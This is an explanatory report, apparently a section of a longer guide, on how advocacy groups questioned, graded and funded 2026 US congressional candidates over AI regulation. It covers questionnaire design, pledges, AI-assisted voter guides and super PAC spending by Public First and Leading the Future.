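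### What a yes is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that 40 of every 100 candidates are real supporters of AI safety legislation, meaning that they would vote for binding rules even if some of their donors objected.

Suppose a group first asks candidates a vague question, such as "Should Congress protect Americans from dangerous AI?" Of the candidates who support AI safety legislation, 95 percent say yes, but so do 70 percent of the others, because agreeing commits them to nothing. The group then asks whether they would cosponsor a specific bill that bars companies from releasing their most advanced models until an outside auditor has tested them. The share saying yes falls to 60 percent among the supporters, because some dislike a detail or won't commit to a text they haven't studied, and to 10 percent among the others.

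| Out of 100 candidates | Vague question | Specific bill |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who say yes | 38 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Others who say yes | 42 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Chance that a candidate who says yes is a supporter | 38 of 80, or 47.5% | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Chance that a candidate who doesn't say yes is a supporter | 2 of 20, or 10% | 16 of 70, or about 23% |

Before asking anything, the group could assume a 40 percent chance that any given candidate was a supporter. A yes to the vague question raises this only to 47.5 percent, while a yes to the specific one raises it to 80 percent. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between supporters' and other candidates' rates of saying yes. Supporters are six times as likely as others to say yes to the bill, but less than one and a half times as likely to say yes to the vague question.

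The last row of the table shows that the specific question misses 16 real supporters, whom a group that treated every no as hostile would mistake for opponents. A no to the vague question is rarer and is stronger evidence of opposition, since a candidate who won't even agree that Congress should protect people from dangerous AI is probably a real opponent. So the specific question is better for finding people to endorse, and the vague one is better for finding firm opponents.

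The 80 percent also depends on candidates not knowing, or not caring, which answer the sender wants. Public First Action has ties to committees with millions of dollars to spend, and most campaigns will guess which answer it wants. The prospect of endorsement money makes candidates keener to answer but also makes their answers less reliable. If it tempts 30 percent of the non-supporters to say yes to the bill instead of 10 percent, 18 of them join the 24 supporters, and the chance that a yes reflects real support falls to 57 percent.

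A group can guard against answers meant only to please it by asking for something slightly harder for the candidate to give. It might ask a Democrat whether she would support a bill that her party's leaders oppose, or ask any candidate to explain a bill's main drawback. It can also ask for a public act, such as adding the position to the campaign website, which an insincere candidate would rather avoid.

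Specific questions get fewer answers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that when possible Democratic presidential candidates were asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI, and about a halt to building data centres, they dodged the question about the pause and struggled to say what they thought about AI at all. Some Democratic strategists fear that this will leave the party unprepared on the issue in 2028. House candidates are less famous and may be less guarded, but those who haven't yet worked out a view will also be tempted to stay vague.

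The test for answers also applies to votes in Congress. When Senator John Cornyn did not return the Texas questionnaire, The Texas Tribune noted that he had voted to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the Senate stripped it by 99 votes to 1. Readers can learn about as little from a nearly unanimous vote as from a yes to the vague question, and the Tribune rightly did not treat Cornyn's vote as his position on preemption.

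### Pledges

A pledge is in effect a yes-or-no question with several parts, but candidates can only record a yes. In 2026 an offshoot of the Political Integrity Project, which campaigns against money in politics, offered candidates a five-promise pledge called the AI Pact. Signers agree to push for mandatory safety reviews of AI models, to support a dividend that would share AI profits with workers, and to ensure that people and companies can sue over harm that models cause. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use for data centres.

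More than 15 candidates for various offices had signed by late summer. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. The founders had talked to AI safety groups while writing the promises, though they said none of those groups funded the pact directly.

Bundling the promises makes a signature hard to interpret, because a candidate who cares only about data centres can sign. It also excludes candidates who badly want safety reviews but dislike the dividend. The dividend and the limits on data centres probably help to explain why no Republican had signed, although the organisers said they would welcome some. By asking open questions on the same five subjects, a group could have found a Republican who agreed with two of the promises.

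A pledge's fixed text makes a broken promise easier to prove, but only if the text is precise. The Cancer Promise, for instance, commits candidates to what ACS CAN calls "sustainable annual increases" in research funding, but leaves out the amount. A member of Congress who voted for a very small increase could claim to have kept the promise. "Mandatory safety reviews" is similarly vague, because it doesn't specify which models need a review, who does it, or what happens if a model fails.

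In the Nebraska race, two ways of sorting candidates on AI safety favored opposing candidates. Osborn had promised to push for mandatory reviews, while the Republican PAC with ties to Public First Action had supported his opponent, Senator Ricketts, over chip exports. Both efforts were presented as ways to make AI safer, but a voter who relied on only one would not have known about the conflict.

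### Who writes the reply and who reads it

Most campaigns receive many questionnaires, and the candidate will not write every answer. The union federation AFL-CIO seems to expect this, since it asks for the campaign manager's name, email address and mobile number on the first page of its *2026 Congressional Candidate Questionnaire* (2026). An answer drafted by a manager or consultant can still bind the candidate once it is public. But it is weaker evidence of what the candidate understands, and a chatbot can now write a polished paragraph about AI audits in a few seconds.

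A short conversation helps, because the candidate has to explain the answer without a draft. Regulating AI, an organisation that produces interviews on AI policy, used interviews instead of a questionnaire. Chowdhury (2026), in *'AI on the Ballot' series aims to spotlight candidates' views*, reports that it planned 20 episodes with midterm candidates on AI policy, jobs and innovation. But interviews are slow, and 20 episodes would cover only a small fraction of the candidates. Those who volunteer are also likely to be the ones who enjoy the subject.

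Campaigns may also pay more attention to questions from people who can vote for them. The website Amendment lets residents co-sign a request and sends it to the campaigns in a congressional district once enough people there have signed. One request, *Pass Binding Safety Rules for Advanced AI*, had 419 signatures at one count, an average of less than one for each of the 435 House districts. A campaign would have little reason to worry about a request with so few local signatures.

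The group also has to decide whether to publish the answers. If it keeps them private, candidates can admit that they are unsure or that they disagree with their party. But they can also tell a safety group one thing and an industry group another without anyone outside noticing. Voters can hold the winner to published answers, though these are likely to be more cautious. A group can compromise by telling candidates at the start that it will publish the yes-or-no answers and keep the comments private. It shouldn't leave the matter unclear, because a careful campaign manager will then assume that everything may end up in an opponent's advertisement.

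### How to score the answers

Vote Smart calls its candidate survey the Political Courage Test. According to its *About the Political Courage Test*, candidates who answer pass, whatever their answers are, and those who refuse fail. The Center for AI Policy used much the same principle for its red, yellow and green lights in 2024. This is fair to all sides, but it doesn't help a group decide whom to endorse.

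A group that scores content has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. It might give no points for concern about AI, one for a general policy, and two for a specific law the candidate says they would vote for. On this scale, Macy's remarks would get no points for safety testing, however strongly she feels. Two people should score each reply separately, without seeing the candidate's name or party, because scorers can easily read too much into an answer from someone they already like.

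A total score can hide important differences between candidates. Suppose a group gives up to two points for each of Public First Action's six topics. One candidate gets zero on whistleblowers, and another gets zero on the division between federal and state law because she would override every state AI rule and put nothing in its place. If both get full marks on the other five topics, they each score 10 out of 12. Most safety groups would consider the second candidate much worse, so they would need to weight the topics or set a minimum score for the essential ones.

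### Why most candidates do not reply

Vote Smart has the longest record of how many candidates respond. In 1996, 72 percent of congressional candidates answered its survey, and in 2020 only 24 percent did. The entire drop had happened by 2012, when Vote Smart (2012) reported a record low of 23 percent, although the organization's press releases describe a long and dramatic decline. The rate barely moved after that, at 24 percent in Vote Smart's *2016 Congressional Political Courage Test Results* (2016) and 26 percent in Vote Smart (2018). Around the time of the 2016 survey, a board member gave the Illinois radio station WTAX a lower national figure of 20 percent, perhaps because some replies had not yet arrived.

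Campaigns that didn't answer Vote Smart's questionnaire usually said they feared opposition research and attack advertisements that used their answers. They gave this reason in 2018 and 2020, as presidential campaigns had in 2007. It may not be the whole truth, since it sounds better than saying they were too busy or that answering wouldn't win them votes. But the fear is sensible, because answering gets a candidate the attention of only the few voters who read surveys, while giving every opponent statements to quote.

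The candidates most likely to win seem to be the most reluctant to answer. Public News Service (2007) quoted a Vote Smart spokesman as saying that the presidential campaigns able to raise the most money were generally the least willing to respond. Those who had not responded included Hillary Clinton, Rudy Giuliani and Barack Obama, who won the election. Eric Herzik, a Nevada political scientist, told the Nevada Appeal that minor-party candidates often relish such tests because they welcome any attention, even an attack. Vote Smart's 24 percent response rate includes minor-party candidates, so the rate among serious contenders may well be lower.

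Herzik also complained that the questions often leave no room for nuance. A Vote Smart board member told WTAX that candidates may answer in their own words and skip any question. Both can be right, because an opponent can quote the ticked box and leave out the explanation. A comment field therefore probably won't persuade many nervous campaigns to respond.

Candidates showed the same reluctance to answer the 2026 surveys that included AI. None of the three main Republicans in the Texas Senate race answered The Texas Tribune, despite repeated requests. Hagi recounts that Ben Cline, the incumbent in Virginia's 6th district, did not respond to calls to two offices or emails to five members of his staff. Including McGuire, five Republicans did not reply, and all five already held public office. These cases are too few to show whether party or incumbency explains the silence, but AI is unlikely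 to have been the reason, since the surveys covered many subjects.

A questionnaire from an AI group gives candidates more to gain and more to lose than these surveys do. A friendly answer might bring an endorsement or help from a super PAC, which Vote Smart can't offer, but it might also bring an attack. Axios reported that pro-industry super PACs had targeted Bores because he co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced models. A candidate who read about that might hesitate to support a similar federal law in writing.

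A candidate's silence is only weak evidence of opposition when most candidates don't reply. If 30 percent of the 40 supporters and 20 percent of the 60 others in the earlier example reply, there are 24 replies. These rates are also invented, but the total matches Vote Smart's 2020 response rate. Of the 76 candidates who don't reply, 28 are supporters. A silent candidate therefore has about a 37 percent chance of being a supporter, barely lower than the 40 percent among all 100 candidates. A list shaming everyone who didn't reply would include 28 of the 40 potential allies.

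### Whether an early question can backfire

Some candidates have no view on AI when a questionnaire arrives, and people who would rather wait to send one worry that asking too early will turn these candidates into opponents. A campaign manager with a deadline may ask a donor or a party consultant what to say, then write that the candidate opposes "heavy-handed regulation". Changing that answer after it is published makes the candidate look weak, so the group that sent the questionnaire may have to lobby that person for years.

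The usual reply is that the question leads to a candidate's first briefing on AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that works on the harms of technology, claims in its *Voter Guide* (2026) that most candidates "haven't had the bandwidth" to understand how AI works, let alone how to regulate it. It also planned a guide for campaigns. If the claim is right, somebody will give these candidates their first explanation of AI, and a safety group that keeps quiet leaves that to the industry's lobbyists.

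Both accounts are plausible, and which one holds probably depends on how the questionnaire is designed. The risk is greatest when a group demands a yes-or-no answer on a subject the candidate has never considered, then publishes the answer. Preemption is the worst topic in this respect because the industry has a short, attractive answer (one rule instead of fifty), while the safety groups' answer takes several paragraphs. The risk is much lower when the question is open-ended, "undecided" is an acceptable answer, and the group keeps the response private.

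Candidates who haven't committed themselves can also change position quickly. In February the Tribune found no public comment from Ken Paxton on preemption, although he had investigated chatbot platforms as attorney general. Later in the campaign he released a plan for data centres that would make them legally liable for chatbots that undermine children's safety. A printed answer to the paper in favour of preemption might not have stopped him, but it would have made releasing the plan more awkward.

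Sending a briefing with the questions makes a hasty "no" less likely, but it also makes the answers poor evidence of what candidates believe. A candidate who has just read two pages on why outside audits matter can repeat the arguments without believing them. In terms of the earlier example, the briefing raises the share of non-supporters who say yes. A group that wants both benefits could send an open question first, offer the briefing after it has the reply, and ask about a specific bill a few months later. By then the campaign will have had time to hear from the other side as well.

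## Voter guides and public records of candidates' positions on AI

When candidates ignore a questionnaire, or a group doesn't want to take sides, the group can still give voters questions to ask, or collect the candidates' past public statements. Collecting statements gets around the low reply rates that Vote Smart recorded. But someone still has to interpret each statement, and for some of the newest records an AI model did most of the interpreting.

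### Questions for voters to ask

For the 2026 midterms, the Center for Humane Technology (2026) published five questions for voters to ask any candidate. They cover regulation, jobs, the accountability of AI companies, children's use of chatbots, and communities' say over AI projects. Voters then grade the reply green, yellow or red. Green is for a candidate who understands the problem, "has actionable solutions" and puts the public interest first. Yellow is for one who is broadly aware of the problem but may not have a grasp of solutions, and red is for one who dismisses it and may be repeating the industry's arguments.

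These colours, unlike those of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 traffic lights, depend on what a candidate proposes, so a promise to repeal every AI rule would almost certainly be rated red.

Voters judge the replies themselves, so two people who hear the same reply can judge it differently. The center describes possible replies for each colour, which helps, but voters will disagree about whether a candidate really puts the public first. It also warns voters to consider the office, since a candidate for mayor may know a lot about local data centres and little about federal law.

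The choice of topics is a bigger problem for people mainly worried about catastrophes, since none of the five questions covers that risk. A candidate could earn five greens without having any view on whether companies should test their models for the ability to help make biological weapons.

The Center for Humane Technology's parallel guide for campaigns covers five challenges, including jobs and children. As with any briefing, the drawback is that candidates who have studied it can give green answers without much conviction. The voter guide names no candidates, so it carries less legal risk for a nonprofit than grading them by name would. For candidates' actual positions, the center refers readers to another site, ontheballot.ai, but doesn't say who runs it or how they classify candidates' statements.

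For its interview series, RegulatingAI promises both nominees in a race the same written invitation on the same day, the same format and the same running time. It tells guests the topics in advance and gives each campaign free video clips afterwards. Both make taking part attractive, though knowing the topics also gives campaigns time to prepare. RegulatingAI lists Ben Cline, the Virginia congressman who did not answer the public broadcasters' survey, among its past guests, so a politician who ignores a survey may still talk about AI when the format suits him.

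### Amendment's file on each candidate

Amendment forwards residents' co-signed requests to campaigns and keeps a page for each candidate. For example, each entry in *Mary Peltola*, its page on the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, has a one-line summary such as "Supports banning factory trawling in Alaska fisheries", followed by the candidate's own words, a link to the source and a date, so readers can quickly check the summary.

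In October 2026 the page listed Peltola's positions on seven subjects, including veterans' pay and abortion, but none on AI. Most came from her campaign website, so the campaign had largely decided which subjects appeared. Her position on abortion came from a questionnaire by four Alaskan news organisations. Answers to a local newspaper's questions about AI could reach other voters in the same way, so safety groups have a reason to persuade newsrooms to ask them.

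Visitors can press a button to request a missing position. The campaign can also claim the page, publish positions and accept contributions there. Amendment lists no position on AI for Peltola, and until someone adds one, readers can't tell whether Peltola has no view or has expressed one elsewhere.

The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission's official guide, *Candidate Compass*, puts candidates who don't respond at a greater disadvantage. Candidates and voters answer the same questions, and the guide shows voters which candidates gave similar answers. Participation was optional for candidates in 2024, and those who didn't take part could not be matched even with voters who agreed with them.

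### Sorting members of Congress by what they have said

For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur used sitting members' speeches, bills and posts to sort them into those generally critical of AI, those generally positive, and a mixed group. She found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. Nearly 60 percent of the Democrats she classified were critical, and nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive.

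Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Press staff for Democrats she had labeled critical also sent anxious messages, and she moved about a dozen of those Democrats to another group. Representative Dave Min of California had said at a roundtable that he feared that, without serious thought about AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before discussing its dangers, and she changed his label to "mixed".

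This may not have made the record more accurate. Min made the roundtable remark without a label in mind, whereas his later statement shows how he wanted to appear once he was thinking about one. By writing to the members, Mathur had in effect sent them a one-question survey, with the usual incentive to give a safe answer. A better record would include both the remark and the statement, with their dates.

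The label "critical" also covers very different concerns. Mathur cites a remark by Senator Ron Wyden about Americans' privacy as an example of a critical statement. A voter who wants limits on the most advanced systems learns little from finding Wyden in that group.

Roe (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, asked a narrower question and used AI models for almost all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o scored them on how seriously the member takes AGI, how much the member worries about existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), and how far competition with China drives the member's views. For the existential risk score, Roe instructed GPT-4o to look for a danger to humanity and "not just the US".

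Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe judged that only about 20 of the rest took AGI seriously. That group came from both parties, but most of those with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats.

Roe checked many of the quotations against their sources, found few errors, and described GPT-4o's scores as reasonable but noisy. But some entries rest on very little evidence. The only evidence printed for Representative Dan Crenshaw is that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The only evidence printed for Representative Jill Tokuda is a question she asked about whether a nation could lose control of an AI system.

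After the election, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gave the members of the next Congress letter grades. An A or B means that a member has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. By Amram's count, 42 of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 representatives had earned an A or B. He also tracks members' positions on four safety-related policy topics and plans to update the site weekly.

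Claude did all of the initial grading. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and made "a few tweaks", but he had not checked the House as thoroughly. The small number of Senate changes suggests the House grades aren't wildly wrong, although a checker who sees Claude's grade before reading the statements may agree with it too readily.

Even a low error rate matters to someone looking up a single representative. If Claude had wrongly given an A or a B to one in every 20 House members who deserved less, about 17 of the 120 members with those grades would not deserve them. Mistakes in the other direction might leave the total roughly right, but they wouldn't help a constituent whose own representative had the wrong grade.

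Only seven of the members Roe listed in January were senators, against Amram's 42 in November, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Roe listed people who take AGI seriously, including Senators Elissa Slotkin and Pete Ricketts, whom Roe describes as worried mostly or only about losing to China. A senator can also fear an AI-assisted attack without believing that AGI is near. The election also changed the membership between the two counts. Some of the increase may be real, since the Center for Humane Technology also noticed politicians becoming less optimistic about AI as public opinion turned. Roe published the code and estimated that a full run costs about $300, so anyone could repeat the January method on the new Congress for a fairer comparison.

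Amram published his record on 19 November, more than two weeks after the election and too late for voters to use. It is more useful for lobbying and as a baseline for judging what members do later. Amram applied it to the contest for the Senate Democratic leadership, pointing out that Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, had a strong A while Schumer had a B.

Amram also found a similar project, DConAI.org, and proposed a merger. He says its creators cover more topics and chart support over time but have done less human checking. Other people track campaign money instead of statements, and *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* describes one such project.

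Readers need to see the candidates' quotations, whatever method a guide uses. OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians* scores 100 senators for "AI governance alignment" and gives 100 percent to both Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican. It also lists a confidence figure, 66 percent for Hassan and 60 percent for Thune, and five columns headed P1 to P5, but no statement by either senator appears next to the score. A voter can't tell from the list what the two agree about, or even whether a high score means support for stricter rules.

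| Method | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out | Where errors are likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Humane Technology | A candidate's reply to a voter | The voter | Green, yellow or red | Voters apply the standards differently, and candidates may rehearse |
| Amendment | Campaign websites and questionnaires | Whoever writes the one-line summary | Summary, quotation, source and date | Campaigns leave subjects out |
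| NOTUS | Statements and bills | A journalist, after hearing from members' offices | Critical, mixed or positive | One label covers different worries, and offices soften their positions |
| Roe | Statements that Claude found online | GPT-4o | Scores on three subjects | Claude misses statements, and some scores rest on thin evidence |
| Amram | Public statements, including social media posts | Claude, then Amram | Letter grades and positions on four topics | The House grades had less human checking |

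### How two methods classify the same sentence

Amram supports Van Hollen's A with a post in which the senator wrote, "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Frontier models are the most advanced ones. The statement is unusually direct for a politician, and it clearly fits a grade for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

Suppose a voter asks Van Hollen what he thinks about regulating AI and he replies with only that sentence. Under the Center for Humane Technology's standards, the reply deserves a yellow because he recognizes a problem but doesn't offer a solution, and a green requires one. This rating applies only to that reply, since Van Hollen may well have offered solutions elsewhere.

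Both verdicts are fair. Amram's grade measures how seriously a politician takes the danger, and the center's colours also measure whether the politician knows what to do about it. The two ratings could also disagree the other way round. A candidate with a detailed plan to make companies pay when chatbots harm children would probably get a green, but that plan wouldn't show concern about a catastrophe. Voters would want to know both, and a single colour or letter doesn't show both.

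### Who uses the guides

No usage figures have turned up for the Center for Humane Technology's guide, ontheballot.ai, or Roe's and Amram's records. Amendment displays some counts on its pages. Peltola's page showed that 272 people had publicly endorsed her campaign and that eight of them had pledged their vote, very small numbers for a statewide race. In a press release, RegulatingAI claims more than 200,000 subscribers and over 137,000 views of its interview with Scott Wiener, a California state senator, but these figures don't show how many viewers could vote for him.

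Far more voters probably get this kind of information from a general chatbot. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how campaigns are responding. A candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots had no information about his race, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a reference site on elections. Consultants also tell campaigns to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, which chatbots draw on heavily. Public records of positions on AI may therefore matter more as sources for chatbots than as websites that voters visit.

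That adds another source of error. Marketplace also reports that in a Scottish election, a chatbot invented a candidate and gave a voter the wrong district. A less obvious problem arises when a candidate's public record is thin. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia voter used ChatGPT to compare the Senate candidates on immigration. The chatbot listed several positions for Senator Shelley Moore Capito but found less detailed material from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. The same is likely to happen with AI, since many challengers have said nothing about it. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a chatbot may also select facts that push users further towards the candidate they already favour.

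### An experiment with a chatbot guide

The best evidence that a chatbot can work as a voter guide comes from an experiment during the 2024 campaign with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The researchers preregistered their plans, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants used a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, while a comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred.

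According to Stanford Impact Labs, people who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a published summary of the study, adds that a significant share of American adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, though concerns about accuracy and bias remained. Neither account gives the size of the effects, so they could be too small to matter.

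People who say they intend to vote also don't always do so. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a related experiment on California's November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly assigned voters to either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide, and surveyed them three times around election day. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions about the measures, but it had no clear effect on whether they voted or which way.

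Europeans have for decades used another kind of guide, the voting advice application, which asks users for their views on a range of issues and tells them which parties are closest. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, that found these tools raised turnout, influenced people's choices and modestly increased their knowledge. In two experiments during the 2024 British election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that such advice shifted users' party preferences in the direction of the advice. So guides can influence votes, at least where they compare parties across many issues.

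One of the main benefits in the California and Texas experiment was better agreement between voters and the candidates they chose. A guide only about AI could reduce that agreement. Suppose a voter cares a great deal about health care and somewhat about AI. A general guide might show her that Adams agrees with her on both. An AI guide might lead her to Baker, who has a slightly better answer on audits but opposes everything she wants on health care. She would know more about AI policy but end up with a representative who agreed with her less. This is unlikely when she already knows the candidates well, but quite possible in a primary with five unfamiliar candidates.

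The trust people placed in the chatbot may not carry over either. It used Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data, while most AI guides come from people who openly want more regulation or more attention to catastrophic risk. The researchers also recruited participants and gave some of them the chatbot, whereas a safety group has to persuade voters to open its guide. Stanford Impact Labs notes that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use voter guides, although they probably have the most to learn from them.

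## From a candidate's position to an endorsement and campaign money in 2026

Voter guides help only the people who look for them, but advertisements reach other voters too. In 2026, the largest groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements. Groups didn't always endorse a candidate in the races where they spent money. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the industry-backed network Leading the Future had, at one count, endorsed 13 candidates but spent money in 21 races.

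Most of the money went to independent expenditures. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on technology companies' political spending, lists some typical ones from mid-June. Jobs and Democracy PAC paid about $145,000 for television ads and $172,000 for online ads supporting one House candidate, and a rival committee paid $32,000 to print and send mail for another.

### Three groups and their donors

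Public First is a network of Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that announced the candidate questionnaire, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the company had given nothing more by the end of June. Individual Anthropic employees also gave to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei and almost as much from researcher Peter Lofgren.

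Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started advertising in mid-October for candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

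The Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC, launched on 18 June 2026 with money from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded it. The group claimed about $5 million at launch but reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of the month, so it had either already spent most of the money or was still waiting for it.

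| | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | One 501(c)(4) and three super PACs | One super PAC | Four super PACs and one 501(c)(4) |
| Main known donors | Anthropic, its chief executive and its staff | Tech employees, unions, parents | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| What it wants | Transparency, whistleblower protection, room for state laws | Strong safety rules, workers' rights, less election money from AI billionaires | Light rules in a single national framework |
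| Candidate questionnaire | Announced in February 2026 | None known | None known |
| Independent expenditures in congressional races | $26.4 million by its two partisan arms | At least $1.3 million | $37.3 million |

Which of the two big networks spent more depends on the measure. Leading the Future was well ahead in independent expenditures, which super PACs must report to the FEC and which the table uses. But a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit after the election gives totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These totals are larger than the table's, presumably because they include other spending, such as issue advertising, overheads, state races and gifts to other committees.

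Estimates of the Guardrails Alliance's spending vary because two summaries of the same TechCrunch article disagree. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent more than $1 million against two House candidates combined, while the other summary reports more than $1 million against each. The table uses the lower figure and adds $300,000 for a candidate the group supported.

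### How they chose whom to back

Public First Action's policy priorities, listed on its website, include preserving states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to tell lawmakers ahead of time what they are doing with advanced AI. In Axios's *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Leading the Future said it judged candidates by their "commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users.

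Supporters of a national framework argue that one rule would be more convenient than fifty, and that state laws slow American companies down while Chinese competitors catch up. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that with the wrong policies America could lose its lead in AI and with it "economic strength and national security" (Fortune, 2025).

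Both networks support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws. Build American AI urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which proposes replacing state laws that impose undue burdens with a "minimally burdensome national standard."

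No public evidence has turned up that a questionnaire answer decided any of this spending. The groups had easier ways to find out where candidates stood. The Texas Tribune noticed that many candidates who received AI money had already signalled their support for the technology on their campaign websites. Colin Allred, a Democrat trying to return to the House from Dallas, had a chatbot on his site that would list his AI policies on request, including a federal framework that left state laws in place. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the PACs were trying "to elect kindred spirits", not to change anyone's mind.

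This takes less work than a questionnaire, but it favours candidates who have already written something about AI. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned a more formal test. It said it would score lawmakers on how far they supported President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose.

Leading the Future also seems to have picked candidates who were likely to win. In Texas it spent about $748,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans with Trump's endorsement. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that both won more than half the vote in crowded primaries, so neither race was close. The network modelled itself on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says Fairshake spreads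 fairly small sums across races its candidates were always going to win, which rewards loyalty and improves its win rate.

That makes sense if the aim is access. A group that wants to stop a federal law needs only enough allies in one chamber, or in the White House, and those allies can have little record on AI. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which would take a federal law. To pass one, it needs members who will vote for a difficult bill, and a congressman who was grateful for campaign mail in March may not do so.

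The table lists some of the candidates each network supported and what they had done or said about AI. The sums for Democrats and for Public First's Republicans come from filings up to 1 December, compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its companion pages, *Think Big* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Candidate | Network | Spent in support | Record or stated position on AI |
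|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D, New York) | Public First | $15.03 million | Co-wrote New York's RAISE Act |
| Valerie Foushee (D, North Carolina) | Public First | $1.62 million | Co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas) | Public First | $1.49 million | Stronger chip export controls and better security at AI labs |
| Celeste Maloy (R, Utah) | Public First | $999,000 | Introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks |
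| Alex Mealer (R, Texas) | Public First | $905,000 | Uniform national rules |
| Colin Allred (D, Texas) | Public First | $400,000 | Federal rules that leave state laws in place |
| Ben McAdams (D, Utah) | Leading the Future | $1.13 million | "Federal guardrails" to make AI careful and transparent |
| Ritchie Torres (D, New York) | Leading the Future | $1.12 million | Introduced a bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation" |
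| Jimmy Panetta (D, California) | Leading the Future | $599,000 | Federal legislation that preserves competitiveness |
| Jessica Steinmann (R, Texas) | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Fewer regulations, to stay ahead of China |

Public First Action's support for Mealer is surprising. She told the Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform rules across the country and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. That is close to Leading the Future's position and conflicts with that of Public First Action, which says it wants to keep state authority. Allred, who holds the opposite view on preemption, received money from the same network. Perhaps Mealer satisfied Public First on another question, such as national security. But a voter who used its support to infer the candidates' views on preemption would have been wrong about one of them.

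### New York's 12th district

The two networks' biggest fight was over the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman who once worked for the software company Palantir, was running partly on his work on the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated". Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supports the network, dismissed Bores as a "random legislator" who wanted to slow the industry down and make America lose to China.

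By the final filings, Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million in his favour, more than half of everything the network's two partisan arms spent on congressional races. Most of that spending came after the first quarter, for which the PAC had reported spending nearly $470,000 on Bores. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Public First Action then sent the PAC nearly $10 million between April and June, and Public First PAC sent another $3.3 million. The network therefore seems to have been responding to Leading the Future's attacks as much as rewarding Bores for his record. Its organisers likewise attributed their fundraising to a backlash against the other side's spending.

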